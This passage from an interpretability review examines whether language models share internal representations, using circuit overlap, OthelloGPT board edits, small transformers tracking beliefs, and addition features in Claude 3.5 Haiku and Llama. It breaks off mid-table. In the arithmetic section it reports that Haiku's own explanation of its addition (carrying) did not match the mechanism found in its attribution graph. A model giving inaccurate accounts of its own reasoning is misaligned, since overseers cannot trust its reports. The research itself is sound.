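a = (1, 0) and b = (0.97, 0.243)

Similar vectors can have separate readers. The vectors a and b are only 14 degrees apart, but a reader with input weights (0, 10) receives nothing from a and 2.43 from b, while another with weights (10, −39.9) receives 10 from a and almost nothing from b. In Cheng and Zhang's tests, similarity between the activations of two tasks correlated only weakly (0.31) with how well swapping them worked. Dissimilar directions can also have the same reader, if its weights pick up both.

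### Why overlapping circuits aren't enough

Another argument for sharing is that circuits for different tasks overlap. A circuit is the set of components that matter for a task, and researchers count how many components two circuits have in common. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues, who found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for completing names also served a task about coloured objects. Merullo and colleagues took this as a sign of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani asked how much the circuits would overlap for tasks with no obvious algorithm in common, such as addition and school science questions.

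Circuits for different tasks shared many components. With one selection method, their average overlap was 0.56, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits found by two selection methods for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method mattered more than the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits: 14 whole MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the token that marks the start of the text.

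Single neurons were much more specific to a task than whole components. Switching off a task's own neurons reduced its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than switching off another task's neurons did, compared with 0.7 points for whole components. Sparse features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as neurons. Addition was an exception among the whole components. Removing only the components outside the other task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

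These results make the 78% figure much weaker evidence, because high overlap can simply mean that both tasks need general-purpose components. They don't refute the figure, which concerns attention heads in a different model and two similar tasks.

Neither result settles whether a variable is shared, because overlap between the components that read a representation doesn't measure how many representations there are. Two tasks can use the same MLP block but different variables inside it. The circuits for the capital and language questions can also read one France representation through entirely different neurons, and would then show little neuron-level overlap.

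### Choosing an arrangement by description length

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma and colleagues try to compare the possible arrangements at once. They save the model's internal state at the end of a text and only then draw a question at random, so the state can't depend on the question. The texts describe relations between objects, the contents of a program's memory, or a set of premises and rules. To answer, the model must compare, update or combine these facts. Some pairs of states give the same answer now but different answers after a further step. For example, two program states might both hold 5 in one register, but hold different values there after an instruction copies another register into it.

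For each arrangement, they train an encoder that compresses the saved state and a decoder that reconstructs it well enough to predict the model's answers. The shared arrangement has one encoder for all questions, while the local arrangement has six separate encoders. The mixture has four components and a gate that chooses among them for each question. The distributed arrangement has sixteen components.

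They then compare description lengths. The data come in 20 blocks. A system trained on the earlier blocks predicts the next one and pays −log p for the answers that occur, so it pays less if it learns quickly. There are also charges for the system's parameters and complexity:

description length = prediction cost + parameter cost + complexity penalty

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm version of a bit. Distortion in the table is the average difference between the model's answer probabilities before and after compression.

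| Arrangement | Length, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Distortion | Length, Llama-3-8B | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 | 1.187 | 0.328 |
| Local | 1.508 | 0.343 | 1.481 | 0.331 |
| Mixture | 1.672 | 0.349 | 1.594 | 0.336 |
| Distributed | 1.981 | 0.352 | 1.863 | 0.339 |

The shared code was shorter than the next-shortest code by 0.216 nats on Qwen (95% interval 0.161 to 0.278) and 0.294 on Llama (0.208 to 0.391). It was still the shortest on new questions and on a type of text left out of training, but it was hardly more accurate than the others. Distortion was around 0.34 on a measure that can't exceed 0.69 in nats, or 1 in bits, which suggests that none of the four codes preserved the model's answers closely.

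#### Does the penalty favour sharing?

The penalty is 0.02 times the code's rank, or number of dimensions, plus 0.05 times its number of gates. Every code has a rank of 64, which would add 1.28 nats. That is nearly the length of the shared code on Qwen, so some rescaling must happen before the penalty is added. The distributed arrangement's 16 gates would add 0.80 nats without rescaling. This is more than its disadvantage on either model, so the penalty could be why it comes last.

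The shared and local arrangements have no gates and the same rank, so this penalty doesn't obviously explain the gap between them, but the parameter budget might. Both have about 98,000 parameters on Qwen, which is what a single linear map from 1,536 dimensions to 64 needs. If six local encoders share that total, each has much less capacity. Each also has fewer examples to learn from, which raises its prediction loss in the early blocks.

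The comparison is also likely to favour sharing because one encoder can describe several private copies that always agree. The shared arrangement will then win even though every reader has its own copy, as in Network B. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an outside encoder can compress parts that the network itself reads separately, and that an excessive penalty could make the shared arrangement win wrongly. They report that the shared arrangement stayed ahead across a broad range of ranks and complexity settings, but varying the penalty doesn't address the problem of copies that agree.

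#### Interventions and networks with known structure

Evidence about what the network reads has to come from interventions. When Ma and colleagues transplanted the shared code from one text into another, the model gave the intended new answer 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the local code. They also averaged this score with two others, one for leaving unrelated answers unchanged and one for not copying irrelevant content. An intervention that did nothing would score about 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.67, so the combined scores of 0.87 for the shared code and 0.70 for the local one are only about 0.20 and 0.03 better than doing nothing.

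They then blocked the paths that seemed to carry the code to later components. This removed an average of 0.749 of the code's effect, while blocking other paths of similar length and strength removed 0.150. When they blocked paths to several readers, the figures were 0.714 and 0.138. This is good evidence that the model's own computations use the code. However, 64 dimensions could easily hold separate copies for different readers, and blocking the whole code would affect all of them.

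One result points towards separate codes. In tests of three types of operation, transplants succeeded 81% to 88% of the time when the code's original role matched the role of the component reading it, and mostly 0% to 6% of the time when the roles differed. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the code is selective, but separate codes for different roles could produce the same pattern. Swapping groups of dimensions separately and checking every operation would help distinguish the two explanations.

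Finally, they built 16 small transformers with known arrangements and tried to identify each arrangement without being told it. The method was right for 14 of them: all four shared, all four mixed, all four distributed and two of the four local networks. Of the other two local networks, it labelled one as shared and one as a mixture.

One of the 12 networks without a shared variable was wrongly classified as "shared", a rate of 8.3% against a target of below 5%. With so few networks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to almost 40%. The misclassified network was in the class with private copies, where such errors are expected from the argument about description length. A gain in description length is therefore a reason to look for a shared variable, but selective swaps are still needed to confirm it.

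### The fractured-representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues expect copies and fragments to be common. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce representations that are fractured and also entangled, meaning that behaviours that should be independent interfere with each other.

According to *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a fractured representation can stay hidden until someone intervenes. Similarly, networks A and B behave differently only when edited.

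The direct evidence for separate fragments is suggestive but narrow. The clearest case is the pair of small networks that draw a skull, but they differ in more than the training method, since people chose the ancestors of one over many generations. The language-model examples rely on inconsistent answers, which can have other causes. Li and Subramani's neurons vary a lot from one prompt to the next, which fits the hypothesis but also fits a shared variable that different neurons read in different contexts. Against the hypothesis, a single swap of France for China in Claude changed four kinds of answer. This is hard to explain if every question has its own fragment, unless the lens direction happened to combine the fragments.

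The hypothesis is also imprecise about how often fracture should occur, so a few examples of either kind can't refute it. A better test would apply the same selective searches to many variables in many networks and count how often one answer changes without the others.

If the network's representation of France is entangled with others, editing one fragment of it should leave some answers about France unchanged but disturb unrelated answers, such as the traveller's name. Editing a clean private copy would have only the first effect, so a researcher needs control questions about unrelated facts to distinguish the two cases.

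## Worked case: the board state in networks trained on Othello and other small tasks

Othello is a good test of sharing because researchers can compute its hidden state exactly, and the rules determine how a change to that state should affect each of the network's answers.

### Why one square matters to many moves

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Discs never leave the board, and a player with no legal move passes.

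Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the eight-layer network OthelloGPT to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares that players can fill. They trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every other move zero. The network's task at each step is in effect to classify each of the 60 squares as a legal or illegal move.

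The colour of one square can affect the answers to many of these questions. D4 shares a row, column or diagonal with 27 other squares. Three of those are always occupied, which leaves 24 moves whose legality can depend on D4, though only a few of them do on any one board. In the example below, "mine" means belonging to the player about to move, and no other discs affect the three moves.

| Move | Discs on the line from that square | Legal if D4 is mine | Legal if D4 is the opponent's |
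|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | B4 and C4 (opponent's), then D4 | Yes | No |
| D2 | D3 (opponent's), then D4 | Yes | No |
| C5 | D4, then E3 (mine) | No | Yes |

Changing D4 from mine to the opponent's should therefore remove two moves, add one (C5) and leave the rest unchanged. An edit that only damaged the representation would probably not add C5.

The network has to infer a disc's colour, because the disc can flip several times and the list of moves doesn't include colours. It is much easier to work out whether a square is empty, since a square outside the centre is filled if and only if it appears in the list. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) could read whether a square was empty from OthelloGPT with 98.9% accuracy right after the first attention heads. Edits to a square's colour are therefore better evidence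 of a shared inferred state than edits that make a square empty.

### The editing experiments

OthelloGPT's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate on the original test games was only 0.02%.

Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% when trained on the activations of an untrained network.

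To edit a square in the network's internal board state, the researchers adjusted the activations at the latest move until the nonlinear probe classified the square as the new colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on information from before the edit. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour after the first edit, and the new colour persisted only after further edits. Editing five layers worked best.

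For each edited board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N moves and counted the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. They tested 1,000 boards that can occur in play and 1,000 that can't. The second set is a stronger test, because the network can't have memorised answers for boards that no game reaches.

When Nanda and colleagues later labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the same layer. To see why, let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when

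m × t = +1

Even if the network stores m (mine or yours) and t (whose turn it is) along separate directions, no weighted sum of the two gives the sign of their product, so a linear probe for "black" fails. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. The mine/yours coding suits the game because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Some attention heads also attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves.

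Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of a square simply by adding that square's "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer. They also found a direction that represents whether the latest move flipped a square, and removed it to make the network treat a flipped disc as unflipped.

| Edit | Errors without it | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a colour with the nonlinear probe, possible boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
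| Change a colour with the nonlinear probe, impossible boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a colour with the linear directions | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Change a colour with the linear directions, late in the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Remove the "just flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The network's list and the correct list both contain N moves, so each illegal move in the network's list takes the place of a legal one, and a wrong list has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network's list was exactly right on at least 94% of the edited boards.

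The probes' accuracy also needs a baseline, because many discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. The linear mine/yours probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so the network works out most of the flips.

### What an edit to one square leaves open

Without an edit, the network's list contains an average of about 1.3 wrong moves. Each edit therefore tests only one or two changed answers, and the other moves serve as controls. The evidence that one square affects many moves comes from combining results across boards. If the 1,000 edits were spread evenly over 64 squares, each square would get about 16.

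Even so, the low error rates rule out one kind of private copy. Suppose the network had one representation of D4 for moves along rows and columns and another for moves along diagonals, and the edit changed only the first. Many moves along diagonals would be wrong, and the average error would be far above 0.12.

But the edit may have changed several copies, as an edit along u does in network B. Editing several layers makes this more likely, because it could change one copy that some components read in one layer and another copy that different components read in the next layer. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote, or that the network may undo the edit.

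Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time. They replaced the board state represented in the network with the one that a different move would have produced, then compared the network's scores for all moves with the scores it gave when that other move was actually played. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Editing a single layer can therefore produce much of the effect, but the comparison covered only 50 games and measured the overall similarity of the scores, not whether each move was right.

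Editing the board state in the last two layers had almost no effect, although probes there were about 99.5% accurate. By then the network has probably already used the board state to find legal moves, and little computation remains that could read the edited version.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. A network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover much of the board from its activations, but editing this encoded board did not change the network's moves to match. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the eight-layer network. They conclude that shallow networks encode the board without using it to choose moves.

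That conclusion may be too strong for the one-layer network. The edit changed the layer's output, so it could affect only the final output step. That step is essentially a weighted sum, and whether a move is legal isn't a weighted sum of the colours on the board. The edit was therefore almost bound to fail, even if the layer had used an earlier form of the board internally. The result does show that a network can have a readable board and choose mostly legal moves without any later computation reading that board.

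Singh and colleagues tested directly for a second copy of the board state. They trained a probe for each square at the end of layer 5 (counting from 0), removed the directions the probes used, and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they take as confirmation that the board representation is unique.

This is evidence against a spare copy that varies independently, but it can't rule out copies that always agree. In network B, removing u leaves nothing for a new probe to read, even though four readers use four different directions. The 33% figure is surprisingly low, because a probe that always guessed "empty" would be right about half the time on ordinary boards. Unless the three states were weighted equally, the second probe may not have trained properly.

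A better test would find a direction for D4 using only moves along rows, then check whether swapping values along that direction also changes the moves along columns and diagonals. If it does, the computations for different lines probably read one shared representation.

The "just flipped" direction is a possible correlate, since a disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who made the last move. Removing it worked less well than changing the colour but still eliminated most of the errors. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons that best matched a flip at G2. Two of them wrote G2's colour as the opponent's, and the other two did something else. So the flip signal helps to write the colour, but other computations probably read it too.

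### Narrow rules around a shared board

The editing experiments do not examine how the network gets from the board to the moves. In 2024, researchers studied the network's internal computation and concluded that OthelloGPT is probably a bag of heuristics. They found narrow rules in both halves of the computation, including the A4 neuron described earlier, which helps update the board.

In the second half of the network, they looked for neurons that detect a line of discs that makes a move legal. For example, A4 is legal when the opponent has discs on B4 and C4 and the player has one on D4. Othello has 1,036 of these patterns. They scored each neuron with F1, which is 1 only if the neuron is active on every board that contains one of its patterns and on no others. In this half, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, each for a group of patterns that make the same move legal. The neurons in layers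 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns at that threshold and 90.6% at a threshold of 0.9.

The researchers then switched these neurons off. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the move in question by an average of 1.5% and raised the probability of other moves by 0.03%. In the last layer, it raised the probability of the move by 15%, so the neurons there normally lower that probability. The researchers suggest that these last-layer neurons even out the probabilities because the training data make every legal move equally likely.

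The effect in layers 3 to 6 is small, perhaps because several neurons support the same move. Singh and colleagues switched off all the neurons that their decision trees matched to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For moves outside the central 4 × 4 squares, this lowered the move's score by 1.85 when that pattern made the move legal and by 0.68 when a different pattern did, so the neurons are fairly specific to one pattern. But the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of cases, so other components must support it too.

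The evidence supports the earlier description, in which some of these narrow rules write a shared board and others read it. If the network had no shared state, each rule would have to go directly from the list of moves to the legality of one move. A rule for A4 and a rule for D2 would each compute the colour of D4 separately, and no single edit would correct both. The pattern neurons seem to work differently, because their activity depends on the colours of the squares, and Singh and colleagues could predict it about as well from the network's own board directions as from the true board. The edits also worked on impossible boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce.

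The 2024 researchers asked whether OthelloGPT computes the board state with a short algorithm, and said it might have one alongside the heuristics. They didn't claim that it lacks a board state.

One reply to their work was that a neater algorithm might not be possible. A person works out the board one move at a time, using the board after move 39 to find the board after move 40. In a transformer, each layer at move 40 can read only what earlier layers computed at move 39. If each update took one layer, an eight-layer network could make only eight updates, but a game can have 60 moves. The network therefore has to work out the boards after all the moves in parallel, using partly computed information. Rules that are usually right, with corrections in later layers, are a reasonable way to do this.

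The reply also pointed out that a general rule for legal moves would still have to check every square separately, so it might take as much machinery as a separate set of rules for each square. The network may therefore use narrow rules because of the limits of its architecture.

The shared board doesn't explain every move. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. This held even when they checked only the squares that make each move legal. By then most remaining empty squares are near other discs and more likely to be legal, so simpler rules may be enough. Changing a colour still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors, so the board could still override the output of these rules. The late game therefore seems to mix shared and private computations.

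### Structure shared between squares

The linear probe uses 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions are built from common parts. Their probe has one vector r_s for each square s and one vector f_c for each state c (mine, the opponent's or empty). It turns the network's activation into a matrix B and scores each combination by

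score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

Using the same f_c for both squares would help little if "mine" at D4 and "mine" at A1 had nothing in common. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each state, about 58% as many parameters as the original. Compressing the original directions to the same size in a standard way gave only 85%. The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, and about 60% of their nearest neighbours were adjacent squares.

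Edits based on these parts left almost no errors, whether they changed one square or several. This is probably a best case, because the researchers tried a range of strengths for every test board. Lee and colleagues don't claim that OthelloGPT itself stores squares and colours separately. But if the network's own coding is this compact, an edit to D4 also slightly shifts the readings of other squares, because 64 vectors in 52 dimensions can't all be at right angles. A fan-out test should therefore measure the readings of squares the edit wasn't meant to change.

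### Is the shared variable the board or the set of legal moves?

Boards that differ in many squares can have the same legal moves. OthelloGPT's training does not require its output to distinguish such boards, so they are a good test of what the network has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by testing how networks generalise to new tasks.

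Their method, called an inductive bias probe, gives each board a random label of 0 or 1. It trains the network further on a small number of labelled examples, looks at its predictions for new ones, and repeats this with many sets of labels. If x and x′ are two lists of moves and m is the network's prediction after this training, the two measures are

respecting the state = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that the boards are the same)

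distinguishing the state = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′), given that the boards differ)

Both measures are necessary because a network that gave every list the same label would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. A network that generalised from the board would treat two lists alike when they lead to the same board, but the Othello networks tended to generalise from the set of legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of planets. After further training to predict gravitational forces, it produced different, incorrect laws of gravity for different parts of the data.

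The set of legal moves correlates strongly with the board, so the board may not be the right variable to test. All the editing experiments score the network on legal moves, so an edit counts only if it changes which moves are legal. Lee and colleagues excluded edits that leave the legal moves the same. If two boards differ at D4 but have the same legal moves, we can't tell from these experiments whether any later computation distinguishes them.

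Legal moves alone can't explain the probe results, since knowing them isn't enough to predict the colour of every square with 99% accuracy. The two findings are compatible if the middle layers represent the board and later layers convert it into legal moves. Further training on a few examples may then rely mainly on the representation of legal moves, which is closer to the output. But the method measures behaviour after the weights have changed, so it doesn't show which layer the network used for the new task.

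D4 can affect whether each of 24 moves is legal, but this fan-out involves only legality, so it gives little reason to expect the same edit to change the network's estimate of who is winning.

A direct test would be to train a network to predict both the legal moves and each player's disc count. Researchers could then use only the legal moves to find the direction that represents the colour of the disc on D4, and swap that colour on boards where doing so leaves the legal moves unchanged. If the network uses the same internal board for both tasks, each disc count should change by one while the predicted moves stay the same.

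### Small networks with a known hidden state

Some recent experiments use even simpler tasks, in which researchers know both the hidden state and how the network's predictions should depend on it. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with about 4,000 parameters, on groups of three symbols. One symbol gives the value of a cause, positive or negative, and the other two give the values of its effects. Each effect matches the cause with probability p, and the symbols appear in random order.

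After seeing one effect, a network has to predict both the cause and the other effect. Let P be the probability that the cause is positive and Q the probability that the other effect is positive. Then

2Q − 1 = (2p − 1)(2P − 1)

If p and P are both 0.9, the right side is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so Q should be 0.82. If an edit lowers P to 0.5, Q should also fall to 0.5. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the network's activations that represents its belief about the cause, and shifted the activations along it by different amounts. Both predictions changed together and closely followed this formula, most closely when p was largest.

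This is better evidence of sharing than two answers that flip together, because the formula determines how much one should change when the other does. But the cause also appears as a symbol in the data, so the belief direction may partly be a score for predicting that symbol. A stricter test would use a cause that never appears in the data.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by two simulated agents that respond to each other. The best predictor of these sequences keeps a separate belief about each agent's hidden state. When the researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the edit closed about 98% of the gap to the ideal prediction for the new combination of beliefs. That prediction keeps the belief about the other agent unchanged, so an edit that disturbed that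 belief would score lower.

The choice of direction mattered here too. Ehrlich and colleagues could write new beliefs reliably only when they fitted directions that predict the activations from the beliefs. Working backwards from probes was less successful, apparently because some probes had picked up small variations that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. They edited only the final layer's output, so their result doesn't show that several internal components read the same belief.

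The method failed in two setups that included a different kind of agent. The edits closed 69% to 90% of the gap in three cases there, but in the fourth they moved the prediction away from the target (−41%). Preventing the edit from changing the part of the activation that encodes the other agent improved the fourth result to 14%, so the original edit had partly disturbed that agent's belief. Overlap between the two representations didn't explain which setups failed, and the cause is still unknown.

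## Worked case: arithmetic features used in unrelated contexts

In OthelloGPT, many narrow rules read the same internal representation of the board. A language model can also share computation in a different way, by using one small operation on otherwise unrelated problems. Addition is the best-studied example. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature is active in astronomical tables and academic citations as well as in plain sums.

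### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To see what each feature responds to, they measured its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In a plot of this activity with one number on each axis, a feature for the size of the answer appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for final digits appears as a grid.

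The graph has two main paths and a third of intermediate precision. On the path for rough size, features for adding something near 57 feed a lookup feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the path for the last digit, a lookup feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. So 95 is the only nearby sum that fits both paths, and both feed into late features for sums ending in 95.

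This method doesn't involve carrying a 1. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, its reply described the school method, including carrying, but the graph for that longer prompt contained the same lookup and sum features. Researchers can make a similar mistake by looking for the variable they expect. Mueller and colleagues seemed to find a carry variable in a language model by swapping it between sums with and without a carry. In those sums, the tens digit of the answer always changed with the carry. The swaps failed completely on random pairs of sums, so the variable they had found was probably the tens digit.

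The lookup step exists for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If it reads the two numbers a and b separately, its total has the form g(a, b) = p(a) + q(b), so

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

A feature that detects "the sum is 5" in one step must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for those two problems add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this, and a later feature can combine several of them.

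Interventions mostly confirmed the two paths. Inhibiting the feature for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the rough size mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Inhibiting the feature for 9 didn't fit this pattern, because Haiku answered 91 instead of 92, which would have had the last digit of 6 + 6. Inhibiting the lookup feature spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

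### Where else the lookup feature is active

Lindsey and colleagues found the other contexts by reading samples from public text datasets in which the 6 + 9 feature was active. The numbers to add were often implicit.

| Text | Prediction | Source of the 6 and the 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Table of astronomical measurements | A measurement ends at minute 45 | It began at minute 6, and earlier ones took 38 to 39 minutes |
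| Column of monthly costs | The entry after $26,880 begins with 35 | The column rises by about $9,000 a month |
| Citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | The year is 1995 | The volume number is 36, and the year before the journal's founding was 1959 |

The attribution graph for the citation contained five features already identified from simple sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0. The citation doesn't include the founding year, so Haiku had to supply it from what it had learned about the journal in training.

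Suppressing the feature changed the predicted year, mostly by weakening later sum features. Replacing it with the lookup feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 18. This is good evidence that the feature plays the same role in the citation as in the sum.

For the other two contexts, the only evidence is that the feature was active and that adding 6 and 9 would make sense there. Searching for texts by this feature also finds only those in which it is active. To learn how often Haiku adds a 6 and a 9 without it, a researcher would have to collect texts that require this addition and count those in which the swap changes the last digit.

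### Reusing an operation and sharing a value

The 6 + 9 feature is like a function that many parts of a computer program can call. The minute in the astronomical table and the volume number in the citation are different values in different texts, and no answer about one depends on the other. The country in the Marseille example is more like a variable that many lines of code can read, because several answers may depend on it.

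Reusing an operation across contexts is still useful evidence about the format of the values, because "ends in 6" has to reach the feature in roughly the same form whether the 6 belongs to a minute or a journal volume. A common format makes it easier for several computations to read one value. But the model could make one copy of 36 for addition and another for judging whether 36 is more than 40, so finding reuse can't replace the swap test.

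A result that feeds a further calculation comes closer to a shared variable. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the attribution graph, the features for 4 + 5 directly raise the score of "9". The 4 + 5 features also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication when other features indicate that the expression has more steps. The same result therefore seems to feed both the output and the multiplication, although Lindsey and colleagues describe this graph only as suggestive.

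### Narrow neurons and periodic codes

Haiku's addition features resemble the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in four open models. These models could still answer most arithmetic prompts when only about 200 neurons (1.5%) were kept in each middle and late MLP layer. Each heuristic had a limited effect. Switching off all of its neurons reduced accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced accuracy on other sums by less.

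Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division also relied partly on separate neurons. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some of these rules may be parts of a more orderly method that handles each digit separately. A neuron for answers that leave remainder 4 when divided by 5 would help choose the last digit, and one for answers from 200 to 290 would help with the earlier digits. The supporting analysis was small and exploratory, but Haiku's separate path for the last digit is consistent with this interpretation.

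Other researchers begin with how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the vector for a number a as a combination of a itself and four pairs of waves:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of waves gives a position on a circle, which goes around once each time a increases by T. With the straight-line term for a included, the numbers form a kind of helix. Addition amounts to adding angles, as on a clock face. On the circle for T = 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their total is 540°, which is the same position as 180° and stands for a last digit of 5. On the circle for T = 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342° and stand for 95.

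The clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts can both describe the same neuron. A neuron that is active for every answer ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, and its activity also repeats every 10 numbers. However, Ameisen and colleagues found important features in Haiku that waves don't describe well, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

The periodic code also matters less in some models than in others. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to find directions that control the answer to a sum. The most wave-like of these directions recovered 84% of the full set's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

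### Months, weekdays and hours

The strongest evidence of reuse in an open model comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February in later layers, rather than move six steps around a circle of twelve months.

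To test this, Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find the directions that carry the result in each task, then copied results between tasks. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months should produce "February". Such copies succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model answered correctly on its own. Copying the other way, from "six months after August" into a sum, should produce 14. Over 60% of these copies produced the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none produced the name of a month.

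The copied value also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March, as we would expect if the model computes an ordinary sum before converting it to a month. When the model got questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, the copied value still revealed the right sum, such as 30, in 63% of cases, so the addition had often worked and the conversion to a month had failed.

These copies used the combined directions from both tasks, which could have contained a separate representation for each. To avoid this problem, the researchers also trained probes for the periodic code only on sums, then used the probe directions to change the hidden sum in the other three tasks. The answers moved towards the month, weekday or hour that matched the new sum. But the edit needed ten times the normal strength, so later layers probably also use information that it didn't change.

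Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, about 0.2% of that layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The same selection rule identified 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all of them among the 28.

The neurons form groups, one for each period, and the outputs of each group add up to a position on its circle. Llama's neurons have two sets of input weights and multiply the two readings. About 17 of the 28 read the starting month or hour mainly through one set and the number of steps through the other. This is a natural way to add angles, since

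cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It also means that these neurons aren't limited to adding their inputs, so the argument that lookup features are necessary in Haiku's graph doesn't apply to them. A lookup table may therefore be partly a product of the tool. Shi and colleagues note that transcoders can split a computation very finely, and give the addition table as their example. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation.

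### Formats in which the reuse breaks down

A model that can add 44 and 22 in digits may fail when the same sum is written in words. Naganna and colleagues searched three Llama-3 models for the neurons important to symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. The sets for the three formats overlapped most when they contained 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and switching off the shared neurons worsened performance in every format.

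Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the common neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit for each format.

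That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The neurons are in the second half of the network, where the answer forms, so copying them may insert a finished answer. The copy could then repair an error even if the failed run had relied on different mechanisms in earlier layers. The shared neurons also didn't always follow the same rules. For addition, only 53.9% of them received exactly the same labels in all three formats, although the sets of labels overlapped considerably.

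de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found much less reuse across 13 open models. Their prompts included "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", with versions in Spanish and Italian. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest estimated effect on the model's choice between the answers to the plus and minus versions.

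| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
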